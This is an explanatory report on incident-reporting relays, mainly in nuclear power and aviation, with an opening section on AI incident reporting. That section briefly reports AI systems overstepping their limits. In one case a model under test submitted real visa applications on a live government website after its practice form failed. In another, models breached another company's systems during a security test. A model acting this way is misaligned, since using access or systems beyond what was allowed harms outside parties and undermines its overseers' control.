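# How regulators turn one firm's incident report into a warning to the whole industry, and whether this would happen for AI

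## From one firm's report to an industry-wide warning

In industries where one failure can kill people or cut off power, the law often requires a firm to tell a regulator when something goes wrong. In a *relay*, whoever receives that report passes it on, whole or edited, to other firms that may face the same failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear plants, does this when a fault at one reactor might exist at others. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices, and the bodies that track software flaws, have their own versions. Governments have more recently begun to require incident reports from AI companies, but it is much less clear that those reports will reach other AI companies.

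Requiring firms to report incidents to a regulator does not ensure that the regulator will warn other firms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine safety-critical US industries and lists four things a recipient may do with a report: share the information, disclose it publicly, audit someone, or take regulatory action. A regulator that only audits and fines the firm may have done its job, but the firm's competitors learn nothing from the incident. Wei and Heim add that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals need opposite designs. Firms that expect a fine are less likely to give the candid account that others could learn from.

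Reports also get stuck when the regulator is disorganised. A task force of NRC staff examined what the agency did with its large stock of event data. Their *Reactor Operating Experience Task Force Report* (Ader, Barker and colleagues, 2003) describes an agency in which no single group coordinated the screening, information did not routinely reach the technical staff who could have judged it, and few people evaluated what the trends meant. For AI, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has separate criteria for an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a formal arrangement for sharing the contents, so a jurisdiction can have the channel and the duty but lack the arrangement.

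The AI companies that matter most here are the *frontier developers*, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all parties to an industry agreement on sharing threats and vulnerabilities, though the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the details of its use as unclear. An *incident* is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a safety limit. AI incidents can be mundane. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and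 August.

A *near miss* is an event that caused no incident but came close enough to show a weakness. Wei and Heim count near misses as one kind of incident, but the EU AI Act's "serious incident" covers essentially only harm that has already happened, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The State Department processed none of the 20 applications, so that episode could be an incident or a near miss, depending on the definition.

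### The six steps

Relaying a warning begins with someone at the firm noticing the event, which is hard when a failure leaves no visible damage. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security test in summer 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

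The firm then has to report what it noticed. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, though bird strikes are easy to recognise and at least ten other systems supplement the central one. Reporting is less settled for AI. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after a model breaks out. California has a mandatory reporting threshold, but GovAI, a research organisation, notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that state officials thought the OpenAI case, in which the company's agents breached the AI firm Hugging Face, did not meet it.

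Next, the regulator screens what has come in. The NRC's *NRR Reactor Operating Experience Program* (2019), an internal instruction, gives this job to a clearinghouse team that meets regularly and sorts each item into one of two levels. Items that look neither significant for safety nor relevant to other plants go out in summary emails to interested NRC staff. An item gets a closer look if, for example, the event raised the calculated probability of core damage by at least one in a million, resembles earlier events, or shows a new way of failing that the industry could learn from. The novelty criterion can catch near misses that a screen based only on damage would discard. The NRC aims to screen and disseminate more than 90% of this material within 10 days and all of it within 30, but much of the dissemination at this stage is internal, so the target does not measure how soon other plants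 hear.

Someone must then judge whether other firms are exposed. At the NRC, an "issue manager" evaluates how far the problem applies elsewhere and writes a memorandum with recommendations, and a branch chief decides whether to adopt them. If there are too few facts at first, for instance because the plant has not finished its root-cause analysis, the clearinghouse marks the item "continue to follow" and screens it again later. Waiting is sensible, but other plants may be running with the same fault in the meantime.

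If the branch chief agrees, the NRC warns other licensees, usually through a *generic communication*. This is a document sent to a whole class of licensees about an issue that may affect them all.

In the sixth step, the recipients must check whether they have the same problem and fix it if they do. Nuclear plant owners review each generic communication to see whether it applies to their site and write the relevant ones into training and procedures, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #10*. In construction, *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* reports that spreading incident information does not always change unsafe practice, and that somebody has to decide who will act, when and with what resources, and then check whether it made a difference.

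### A record, a notice or an order

Relays differ in what the receiver must do. With an *open record*, the regulator publishes the report where anyone can look it up, but no one is required to read it or act on it. The public reports on medical devices in the United States are an example. A *notice* goes to particular firms, which decide what to do about it; the NRC's "information notices" work this way. An *order* legally requires its recipients to act. For example, an airworthiness directive requires those responsible for aircraft of an affected design to correct the unsafe condition.

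Some NRC messages fall between a notice and an order. Under the agency's *Generic Communications Program*, bulletins and generic letters request information or action from plant owners and typically require a response. The NRC can go further and issue an order.

The form of the warning determines who has to recognise that a failure could happen elsewhere and who has to work out the remedy. With an open record, the regulator may never ask whether the failure is general, and each reader has to recognise that another firm's failure could also happen to them. With a notice, the regulator recognises this for them, and the recipients work out the remedy. With an order, the regulator does both. It presumably needs to be more certain before it acts, which takes time, and it also needs the legal power to compel and a clear description of who must obey.

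### Same design or common cause

A regulator has two main reasons to think that one firm's failure could happen at another. The simpler one is that both firms use the same design. If a part cracks because of its design, every machine built to that design may crack too, and sales or registration records will often show who owns one.

The other reason for an industry-wide warning is that firms with different products share a supplier, a method or a practice. The NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* includes a case of two diesel generators that failed because small pins in the exhaust damper linkage had become brittle. The fault came from how the manufacturer made the pins, so any machine with pins made the same way would be suspect, whatever its design.

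Engineers call this *common cause*, a term that strictly covers shared designs too. The NRC's analysts sort the "coupling factors" that link failures into five classes: hardware quality, design, maintenance, operation and environment. Shared design is still worth treating separately because a regulator can look up which firms are exposed, whereas it must understand why a failure happened before it can find firms that share a bad practice.

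In one of the NRC's examples, a pump fails because of high humidity. Humidity is the *proximate cause*, the condition that anyone on the scene can identify. A steam leak had made the room humid, but the root cause was that a maintenance crew had not properly sealed the pump's control cabinet. A regulator who learns about the unsealed cabinet can warn every plant whose crews follow a similar maintenance procedure, while one who learns only about the humidity has hardly anyone to warn. But the NRC's analysts found that plants' failure reports often do not identify the root cause, so even a well-run screening team may lack the information it needs.

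A warning is worth sending when a failure at one firm means that other firms are more likely to have the same failure. Let A be a given failure at one firm and B the same failure at another. If the two are independent, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), and the first firm's failure doesn't change the second firm's risk. If they share a cause, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where P(B given A) is usually larger than P(B). Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm has a 1% chance of the failure in a year. If the failures are independent, both firms would have it in 1 year out of 10,000. If a failure at the first firm raises the second firm's probability from 1% to 30%, both would have it in 30 years out of 10,000.

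### The chain as a product

Several models of how organisations learn from incidents describe a series of steps in which a failure at any step affects the end result, according to *Designing System Reforms*, an article on incident analysis. US hospitals have failed at several steps. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients. Hospitals failed to capture 49% of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Often staff did not consider the event to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events* reports that hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and that even fewer led to improvements. All of these failures occurred within single hospitals, before any lesson could reach another one.

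For a relay, the chain looks like this:

P(warning works) = P(noticed) × P(reported) × P(recognised as general) × P(sent in time) × P(acted on)

The "recognised as general" factor combines two steps, screening and judging who else is exposed, so the six steps give five factors. The numbers in the table below are invented.

| Noticed | Reported | Recognised as general | Sent in time | Acted on | Warning works |
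|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

Five steps that each succeed four times out of five produce a working warning only a third of the time. Now suppose the regulator is poor at spotting general problems and recognises only 30% of them. The chance falls to 0.12. A law that achieved perfect reporting would lift it to 0.15, while a modest improvement in recognition, from 0.3 to 0.4, would do slightly better. In general, adding a fixed amount to one factor adds that amount times the product of all the others, so the gain is largest at the weakest step. (This ignores cost. Ten points of recognition might require a team of engineers, and ten points of reporting only a clearer form.)

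The formula is correct only if each factor is conditional on the steps before it, such as the probability that a firm reports an event given that it noticed, or that the regulator recognises the problem given that it has the report. Multiplying overall averages gives the wrong answer when something else affects several steps at once, as severity surely does. Suppose half of all events are grave and pass each step with probability 0.95, while the other half are slight and pass each with probability 0.65. The average probability at the first step is 0.8, and using that for every step gives the same 0.33 as before. But the warning works for 77% of grave events and 12% of slight ones, or 44% overall. The simple product therefore underestimates the overall rate and greatly overestimates the rate for slight events, which would include most near misses.

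Improving one step can also make another worse. GovAI recommends extending mandatory AI incident reporting to near misses, and there is a good case for this, since regulators can learn from a near miss before anyone is harmed. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that a wider duty may increase the burden on the authorities that receive the reports, particularly if staff must review them by hand. If the share of relevant events that firms report rose from 0.5 to 0.8 while an overloaded regulator's recognition rate fell from 0.6 to 0.35 (again, invented figures), their product would fall from 0.30 to 0.28. Other firms would then get slightly fewer warnings even though the regulator received many more reports.

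## Nuclear plants: event reports and notices to all licensees

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve sat on top of the pressuriser, the tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure. As coolant escaped, the pressure fell but the water level in the pressuriser rose. The operators apparently took the high level to mean that the reactor had enough water, and they interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant. The incident had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

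Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. This time the valve stayed open for more than two hours. The operators again relied on the pressuriser level and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water no longer covered much of the reactor core, which was severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the flow alone.

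Several people had already worked out that this could happen. One Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that if Davis-Besse had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sent a similar analysis to Babcock & Wilcox that April and waited nine months for a reply. The NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety also received it. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, but the company did not tell its customers, and no one warned the utilities that their operators might make this mistake.

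So engineers in three separate organisations had noticed the problem, reported it and recognised it as general, but nobody sent the warning. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island thought the accident could have been prevented if people had heeded a warning that a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote 13 months earlier. That is plausible, though Three Mile Island was badly prepared to receive warnings. The analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no instructions on how to screen them. They sometimes took several months to pass on a summary, and the reviewer in the training department often took several more. The department held one two-hour class a year on what had happened at other plants. Thirteen months was probably enough time for a warning to get through this process, but only if somebody chose to include it in the class.

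### What plants must report

Nuclear plants now usually report a significant event to the NRC twice. The first report is a notification under the regulation 10 CFR 50.72. For non-emergency events, the plant has one, four or eight hours to notify the agency, depending on the event, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021). For example, it has four hours to report an automatic shutdown of a running reactor.

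The second is a written *licensee event report* under 10 CFR 50.73, due within 60 days of discovery. Plants must file one for, among other things, a condition that their licence prohibits, an event that could have stopped a safety system from working, or a single cause that disabled equipment meant to be independent. They must describe the cause, the corrective action and any earlier similar events at the same plant, but they don't have to say whether other plants might have the same problem. That judgement falls mainly to the NRC's clearinghouse team and issue managers, described earlier.

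The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) amended both regulations to reduce reporting of events with little or no safety significance. This saves work for plants and screeners, but an event can look minor until someone sees what the same fault does under worse conditions, as the 1977 event at Davis-Besse did.

### Notices, letters, bulletins and orders

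Once the NRC decides that a problem may exist elsewhere, it has to choose which type of document to issue. An internal directive lists the options (NRC, 2009). The table below omits two kinds of security advisory that the directive covers, and adds orders, which are legally separate from the other documents.

| Document | Typical use | Must plants reply? | Must plants act? | Review inside the NRC |
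|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Recent operating experience | No | No, and the NRC may not even request action | A branch chief approves the work; no committee review |
| Regulatory issue summary | Staff positions, or endorsement of an industry solution | No; any reply is voluntary | No | Usually an informal committee review |
| Generic letter | Technical problems, often after talks with industry | Yes | No, but the NRC may request action | Committee review and public comment |
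| Bulletin | Significant and very urgent problems | Yes | No, but the NRC may request short-term action | Committee review, which can come after the bulletin goes out |
| Order | Changing, suspending or revoking a licence, or stopping a practice | If the order says so | Yes | Legal justification for any new requirement |

The NRC can demand a reply under 10 CFR 50.54(f), a licence condition that requires a plant's owner to answer the agency's written questions so that the agency can decide whether to change, suspend or revoke the licence. NRC's *Generic Communication Products*, an undated summary, describes the use of this power as standard for bulletins but typical for generic letters only when the NRC could not get the information another way.

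Making plants change something is much harder because of the *backfit rule*, 10 CFR 50.109. A backfit is a change to a plant's design, equipment or procedures that results from a new or amended NRC rule or staff position. Before imposing one, the NRC normally has to show that the change would substantially increase protection of the public and that this justifies the cost. It doesn't have to show this for changes that a plant needs to comply with existing rules or provide adequate protection, but it must document why the exception applies. In an emergency, it can do so afterwards.

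The Committee to Review Generic Requirements, an internal body, checks that staff do not impose backfits without this justification. It exists because a regulator's "request" can be hard to refuse. Without the committee, staff could send a letter that amounts to a new rule, and plants might spend millions complying before anyone had compared the costs and benefits.

An information notice does not go through the committee because it contains no request. Notices are therefore quick to issue, but the NRC gets no reply about whether anybody checked for the problem.

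### Byron, 2012

An electrical fault at Byron Unit 2 in Illinois shows how these documents work in sequence. A nuclear plant takes power from the grid on three conductors, called phases A, B and C. On 30 January 2012 an insulator broke and phase C came loose. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have. The plant should also have disconnected its safety equipment from the damaged supply and started its emergency diesel generators, but it did neither.

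The cause was a design flaw. Two relays monitored the voltage for the safety equipment, and both had to detect a problem before the plant would disconnect from the grid. One detected the fault between phases B and C, but the other measured the voltage between A and B, which was normal. So the safety equipment stayed connected to a bad supply, and several pumps tripped. About eight minutes after the shutdown, operators turned a switch to check the other pairs of phases, saw what had happened and disconnected the supply by hand. The diesels then started.

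| Date | Step | Days since the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2012 | Fault at Byron | 0 |
| 10 February 2012 | NRC email to another plant, Duane Arnold | 11 |
| 1 March 2012 | Information notice | 31 |
| 27 July 2012 | Bulletin | 179 |
| 25 October 2012 | Replies due | 269 |
| 26 February 2013 | NRC summary of the replies | 393 |
| 9 October 2013 | Industry's voluntary plan | 618 |
| 6 March 2023 | NRC closes the bulletin | 4,053 |

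The first warning on this list, *Operating Experience regarding Byron Loss-of-offsite-power event* (Feintuch, 2012), was informal. It gave Duane Arnold, a plant in Iowa, the event notifications from Byron and related reports from other plants, and said that no action was necessary. The industry also spread the news itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a body it created after Three Mile Island. According to slides from Exelon, Byron's owner, INPO briefed other companies by webcast and issued its own report listing actions to take.

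The NRC (2012) then sent its information notice to every holder of a reactor operating licence or construction permit, 26 days before the agency's special inspection team reported on Byron. The notice explained the relay problem in enough detail for engineers at other plants to look for it. It required no action or written response.

The NRC took another 148 days to issue the bulletin. Under 50.54(f), it required each licensee to explain in writing how its plant would detect a lost phase and respond automatically, and what would happen if it could not. It also asked whether the plant's operating procedures included checking the voltage on all three phases. Licensees had 90 days to respond. The agency said that it was only collecting information and had not done a backfit analysis. The bulletin applied to 104 operating reactors, according to an NRC press release, and to four more that companies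 were licensed to build and run.

The replies showed that nearly every plant had the flaw. *Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 27, 2013* (Basturescu 2013) records that, according to the licensees, none of the operating plants' designs could detect the fault and respond to it automatically, although one licensee thought the layout of its plant's switchyard might protect it. An information notice alone could not have established this, because licensees did not have to answer it. The meeting also covered Forsmark 3 in Sweden, where a similar fault had occurred on 30 May 2013. The fault damaged some motors, and the diesels started only after operators had separated the safety equipment by hand.

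### The reports that came before Byron

The NRC had received reports of lost phases years earlier, so the 31 days between the fault and the notice understate how long it took to respond. In November 2005 a connector broke on a line serving two neighbouring plants in New York State, FitzPatrick and Nine Mile Point. The fault went undetected for about three weeks, until the grid operator noticed that one phase was carrying no current. Both plants sent licensee event reports in February 2006. In November 2007 workers at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania found a phase that had been broken for 26 days. The plant's owner reported the break in January 2008.

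The NRC took just over six years after FitzPatrick's report to warn other plants. An earlier warning might have helped Beaver Valley, where a conductor broke more than 20 months after the New York reports. Staff there were testing the line by measuring voltage between phases, which could not reveal the fault because the two good phases induced a voltage on the broken one. FitzPatrick had changed its own procedure to record the current instead, but nothing required it to tell Beaver Valley.

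The NRC did not send a warning in 2006 because the danger was not apparent. The lines at these plants carried little or no load in normal operation, so a broken phase caused no shutdown and no visible damage. Basturescu (2013), in *Summary of February 28, 2013, Public Meeting on Bulletin 2012-01*, reports that NRC staff did not know of the design vulnerability or its safety significance until Byron. All the reports were on the NRC's public website, but a public record of near misses is useful only if someone works out what would have happened under worse conditions. Here, that meant asking what the relays would do if the plant needed the line.

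### From the replies to a repair

The NRC's staff concluded in February 2013 that the vulnerability was real and that the agency should require plants to fix it. But the bulletin stayed open for another ten years, partly because the fix was technically difficult. Exelon found that no existing product solved the problem and evaluated more than 30 possible designs. A badly tuned detector could also disconnect a working power supply.

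NRC staff and the industry also disagreed about the law. The staff thought existing rules already required plants to cope with a lost phase, in which case the compliance exception to the backfit rule would presumably apply. Licensees replied that detecting a lost phase was beyond the design the NRC had approved, and in 2014 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, argued that the rules on protection systems did not cover the new detectors. If the industry was right, the NRC would have to justify the cost of any change it imposed.

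In practice the industry volunteered to fix the problem, and the Federal Register (2023) gives the history. The Nuclear Energy Institute promised in October 2013 that plants would finish by the end of 2017, then moved the date to 2018 and later to 2019. In May 2016 NRC staff proposed a temporary enforcement policy that would let them overlook some violations while plants made repairs. The commissioners rejected the policy in March 2017 and told staff to check that plants were carrying out the voluntary plan. Some NRC engineers had wanted stronger action and petitioned the agency in 2016, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Seven* describes.

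Early detectors kept reporting faults that did not exist, so in 2019 the industry added an option for detectors to only sound an alarm and for operators to disconnect the line by hand. NRC staff reviewed this option under the backfit standard in 2020 and found that automatic disconnection would not substantially increase public protection. About 65% of operating reactors chose the alarm. Twelve reactors that had received the bulletin shut down before dealing with it, including Duane Arnold, which had received the NRC's email 11 days after the fault.

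Every plant had a usable description of the flaw within 31 days, so not all of this time was a failure to warn. Operators who had read the description could check the third phase sooner than Byron's did. The 2020 analysis also suggests that the NRC would have been wrong to order automatic disconnection everywhere in 2012. But the staff took eight years to reach that view, and for much of that time many plants had neither an alarm nor an automatic response.

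### Davis-Besse again

A plant can receive and answer a warning about an accident and still have that accident. In 1988 the NRC sent a generic letter about boric acid, which is in the cooling water of many reactors and corrodes steel when it leaks. The agency asked owners for assurance that they had programmes to find leaks and assess the damage. In August 2001 it issued a bulletin about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid, after inspectors found some at the Oconee plant in South Carolina.

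Davis-Besse received both. The bulletin called for the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001, but Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown the following spring. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant sooner, then accepted a compromise date in February 2002. During the inspection, workers found that acid leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving a cavity where only a thin inner lining held back the pressure.

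In 1977 other plants had not heard about Davis-Besse's problem. The 2002 case was different because Davis-Besse had already heard about the problem from other plants, but its owner and the NRC failed to respond properly. The bulletin did help by prompting the inspection that found the cavity. The earlier generic letter seems to have helped less, although proper attention to leaks would have caught the corrosion years before it became dangerous.

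The NRC warned other plants quickly this time. It sent an information notice five days after the discovery and a bulletin after 11, compared with 31 and 179 days for Byron. It was probably faster because the danger of a hole in a reactor's lid was obvious without a long analysis. The NRC also knew which other plants had similar lids.

### The 2005 audit

After Davis-Besse, the commissioners asked NRC staff to find out whether generic communications worked, and the staff reported that they did. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Generic Communications Program* (2005) found that the evidence did not support this. The staff had planned to examine six to ten documents from a list of 104 bulletins and generic letters. They could not agree on which mattered most and examined only two documents, one of which was a regulatory issue summary that was not on the list. They checked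 these at 12 plants. An NRC statistician told the auditors that even the planned sample would have been too small. The staff replied that they had intended only a case study, which is reasonable, but they had reported the result to the commissioners as if it covered the whole programme.

The auditors also found that the programme stopped tracking a document once the NRC had issued it. Individual project managers then followed up with plants however they chose, using several separate databases. If senior managers wanted to know how many plants had acted on a particular bulletin, staff had to collect the answer from those project managers and other sources. The auditors argued that the NRC had no reliable way to know whether plants were ignoring warnings, though they did not show that any were. The NRC would have had even less information about how plants responded to information notices, which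 need no answer.

The auditors' third finding was that the NRC's security office had issued at least 65 security advisories outside the formal programme between 11 September 2001 and January 2005. The office's managers thought the programme was too slow for urgent threats. Generic communications usually took at least several months, though the auditors pointed to cases where the NRC had issued one within days. Of the 65 advisories, 25 only passed on information. The other 40 went further, for example by requesting action or including what looked like new requirements, without going through the usual review.

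Staff could send a warning faster by skipping the reviews, but then they could not be sure that plants would answer its requests for information. Under federal law, nobody has to answer a government information request of this kind unless it carries a valid clearance number, and the safeguards advisories, the main type at issue, had none until mid-May 2005. The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that plants had grounds to ignore the requests.

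The programme was small, although the NRC called it its primary means of communicating with licensees. In fiscal 2004 the NRC's reactor office spent $43,000 and the equivalent of about six full-time staff on it, excluding work by other offices. The NRC broadly accepted the auditors' four recommendations. Its 2009 directive brought security advisories into the programme and called for an agency-wide tracking system and reviews of effectiveness. The Byron case suggests that follow-up on bulletins improved, since inspectors checked the plants' work and the NRC sent closure letters to almost all the licensees still operating. The case is much weaker evidence about information notices, because the checking was done through the bulletin.

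Researchers have separately used plant data to test whether reactor operators learned from one another after Three Mile Island, which a later section covers.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The industry has been trying to reduce the first round of reporting. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the NRC to abolish the non-emergency notifications under 50.72. In 2021 the commissioners told staff to work on a rule, but not to shift the job of gathering and passing on this information to the NRC's resident inspectors at the plants (Sieracki, *50.72 Proposed Rule*). In June 2024 Furstenau asked the commissioners to approve a proposal to drop only some of the notifications (*Proposed Rule*, 2024).

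Plants were still using the existing system in 2026. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* (2026) describes an April notice in which the NRC sought to renew its event-reporting forms without changing how plants use them. Without the early notifications, plants would still have to file written reports within 60 days, but the first warning to other plants could come later. At Byron, the NRC's email on day 11 contained event notifications, and the information notice went out on day 31, well before the full report was due.

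The NRC is also carrying out a larger overhaul of reactor regulation under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. NRC's *Meeting Details* (2026) lists the topics for the August 2026 public meetings on the proposed rule, and neither event reporting nor generic communications is among them. However, Power Magazine reports that the NRC wants a higher threshold for imposing design changes during construction and operation on plants licensed under Parts 52 and 53, its newer licensing routes. The NRC could then send these plants the same notices and bulletins as before, but would find it harder to require repairs afterwards. Most existing reactors are licensed under the older Part 50.

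## Aircraft: defect reports and airworthiness directives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, can order a repair more easily than the NRC can. It uses an *airworthiness directive*, a legally enforceable rule about an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance (a piece of installed equipment). Under eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in one product and also finds that others sharing its type design probably have the same problem or will develop it. Neither finding involves cost, unlike the NRC's usual test under the backfit rule, though the FAA does publish a cost estimate with each directive.

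A *type design* is the set of drawings and specifications that the FAA approves when it certifies a model. Aircraft built to the same type design should be nearly identical, so the FAA can often tell who else is at risk much sooner than the NRC could after the Byron fault.

### From a defect to a directive

Manufacturers and airlines both report defects to the FAA. The rule for manufacturers is 14 CFR 21.3, which ARSA (2023), a trade association for repair stations, reproduces in its training material. A company that holds an FAA approval for a design or part must report any failure, malfunction or defect that it determines has caused one of 13 listed occurrences. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) includes the complete loss of more than one hydraulic system, and the failure of more than one airspeed, altitude or attitude instrument. The company must also report a defect in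 a product or part that has left its factory if the defect could cause one of these occurrences, so the rule covers some near misses. It need not report failures that it attributes to improper maintenance or use, or that someone else has already reported.

The company must report within 24 hours after it "determines" that a reportable failure has occurred. A manufacturer that takes months to decide may therefore have no duty to report anything to the FAA in the meantime.

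Airlines file *service difficulty reports* about failures and defects they find in service. The FAA collects these in one place, according to its order *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024). Someone who can see several airlines' reports may easily recognize a general fault that looks like bad luck to one airline.

FAA engineers screen the reports in a process called Monitor Safety/Analyze Data. An engineer investigates a possible safety issue and estimates the risk, and then a Corrective Action Review Board decides whether the FAA should require a fix and how soon. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains that the manufacturer designs the fix and the airlines have to carry it out. The FAA therefore depends on the manufacturer for the fix and for much of the evidence that one is needed.

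The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive, takes comments and then issues a final rule. If that would take too long, it can adopt the rule immediately and invite comments afterwards. In an emergency, it sends the directive straight to owners and operators, who must comply without waiting for the rule to appear in the Federal Register.

Each directive has its own compliance time, based on the danger and how long the work takes. An emergency directive can forbid the next flight. For a less urgent problem, airlines might have two years to install a new part, so they can do it during scheduled maintenance.

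Airlines around the world fly the same aircraft models, so a US directive alone would miss much of a fleet. Under international agreements, the *state of design*, usually the country where the manufacturer is based, is responsible for a design's continuing safety worldwide. It sends its findings to other countries' authorities, which normally issue their own directives based on them. For example, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2025) covers flight-control modules on the Airbus A350, which was designed in Europe. An earlier directive required airlines to replace some modules and restricted where they could install others. The FAA updated it after Airbus developed a modification that removed the danger.

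Authorities in other countries can depart from the state of design's decision by requiring a different fix, setting another deadline or declining to act. But they usually have less information about the aircraft, so a mistake by the state of design can easily spread to the rest of the world.

### How the FAA estimates the risk

Before 2011 the FAA had no formal method for assessing most safety problems in large aircraft already in service, and its engineers relied mainly on their own judgement, according to its draft policy *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*. The FAA then introduced the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (March 2025) announced a draft revision. The formulas and guidelines below come from that draft, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology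 (TARAM) Handbook*.

For a fault that is equally likely at any age, the engineer calculates the risk over the fleet's remaining life if the FAA requires nothing:

Fleet risk = F × U × N × T × CP × FIR

The handbook gives the example of a fictional 78-person aircraft. A short-circuited capacitor caused a control unit for the passenger entertainment system to smoke and spark. The engineer searched the records and found eight earlier cases.

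| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Failures per flight hour | 9 in 8.64 million hours, or 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ |
| U | Hours each aircraft flies per day | 2.1 |
| N | Average number of aircraft in the fleet | 335 |
| T | Days until the last aircraft retires | 12,053 |
| CP | Probability that a failure leads to a crash | 0.005 |
| FIR | Deaths per person on board in such a crash | 0.68 |

The first four quantities give the expected number of failures. The fleet will fly another 2.1 × 335 × 12,053 = 8.48 million hours, so about 8.8 more capacitors should short-circuit.

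CP is the probability that a short circuit brings down the aircraft. One of the nine short circuits had burned through its metal case. The engineer guessed that 1 in 20 burn-throughs would start an uncontrollable fire, and that 9 in 10 of those fires would bring down the aircraft. CP is therefore 1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10 = 0.005. With this CP, the expected number of crashes across the fleet is 0.044.

Multiplying by FIR gives 0.03 "weighted events", where each crash is weighted by the share of people on board who die. A crash that kills half of them counts as half an event. This makes the figure slightly different from the expected number of fatal accidents, which would count every fatal crash as one.

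The guideline for action is 0.02 weighted events if the aircraft carries fewer than 150 people, so this fault warrants a directive. For larger aircraft, the engineer also multiplies by the number of people on board, and the guideline is three expected deaths. The fictional aircraft would have fallen below that guideline, with 2.3 expected deaths. Using weighted events alone for small aircraft prevents the FAA from tolerating more crashes in them just because fewer people would die in each.

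The FAA also looks at the risk to one person, with a guideline of 1 in 10 million per flight hour. The risk from the entertainment system was 3.5 in a billion, well below the guideline, but the fleet would make so many flights that the total risk was still too high.

Separate guidelines apply until airlines finish the repair. The FAA considers urgent action if the individual risk exceeds 1 in a million per flight hour, and the aircraft should not carry commercial passengers if it exceeds 1 in 100,000. The expected number of deaths during the repair period should normally stay below three, or below one if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger airline. The review board doesn't have to follow these numbers and can consider other factors. In some cases, the FAA can issue a directive before anyone has calculated the risk.

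The answer can depend heavily on a guess. In the capacitor example, a note on the handbook's own worksheet gives the chance of an uncontrollable fire as 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 20. This is presumably an error in the draft, but it would raise the fleet risk from 0.03 to 0.15. (For problems that worsen with age, such as metal fatigue, engineers instead forecast how many aircraft will develop the defect and multiply by the chance that nobody finds it in time.)

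### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. The sensor on this aircraft was wrong by 21 degrees. MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

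Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November. The next day, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) to owners and operators of the two MAX models in service. They had three days to add a warning and a procedure to the flight manual. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) estimates the cost at $85 per aircraft for an hour's work, or $3,825 for all 45 aircraft on the US register.

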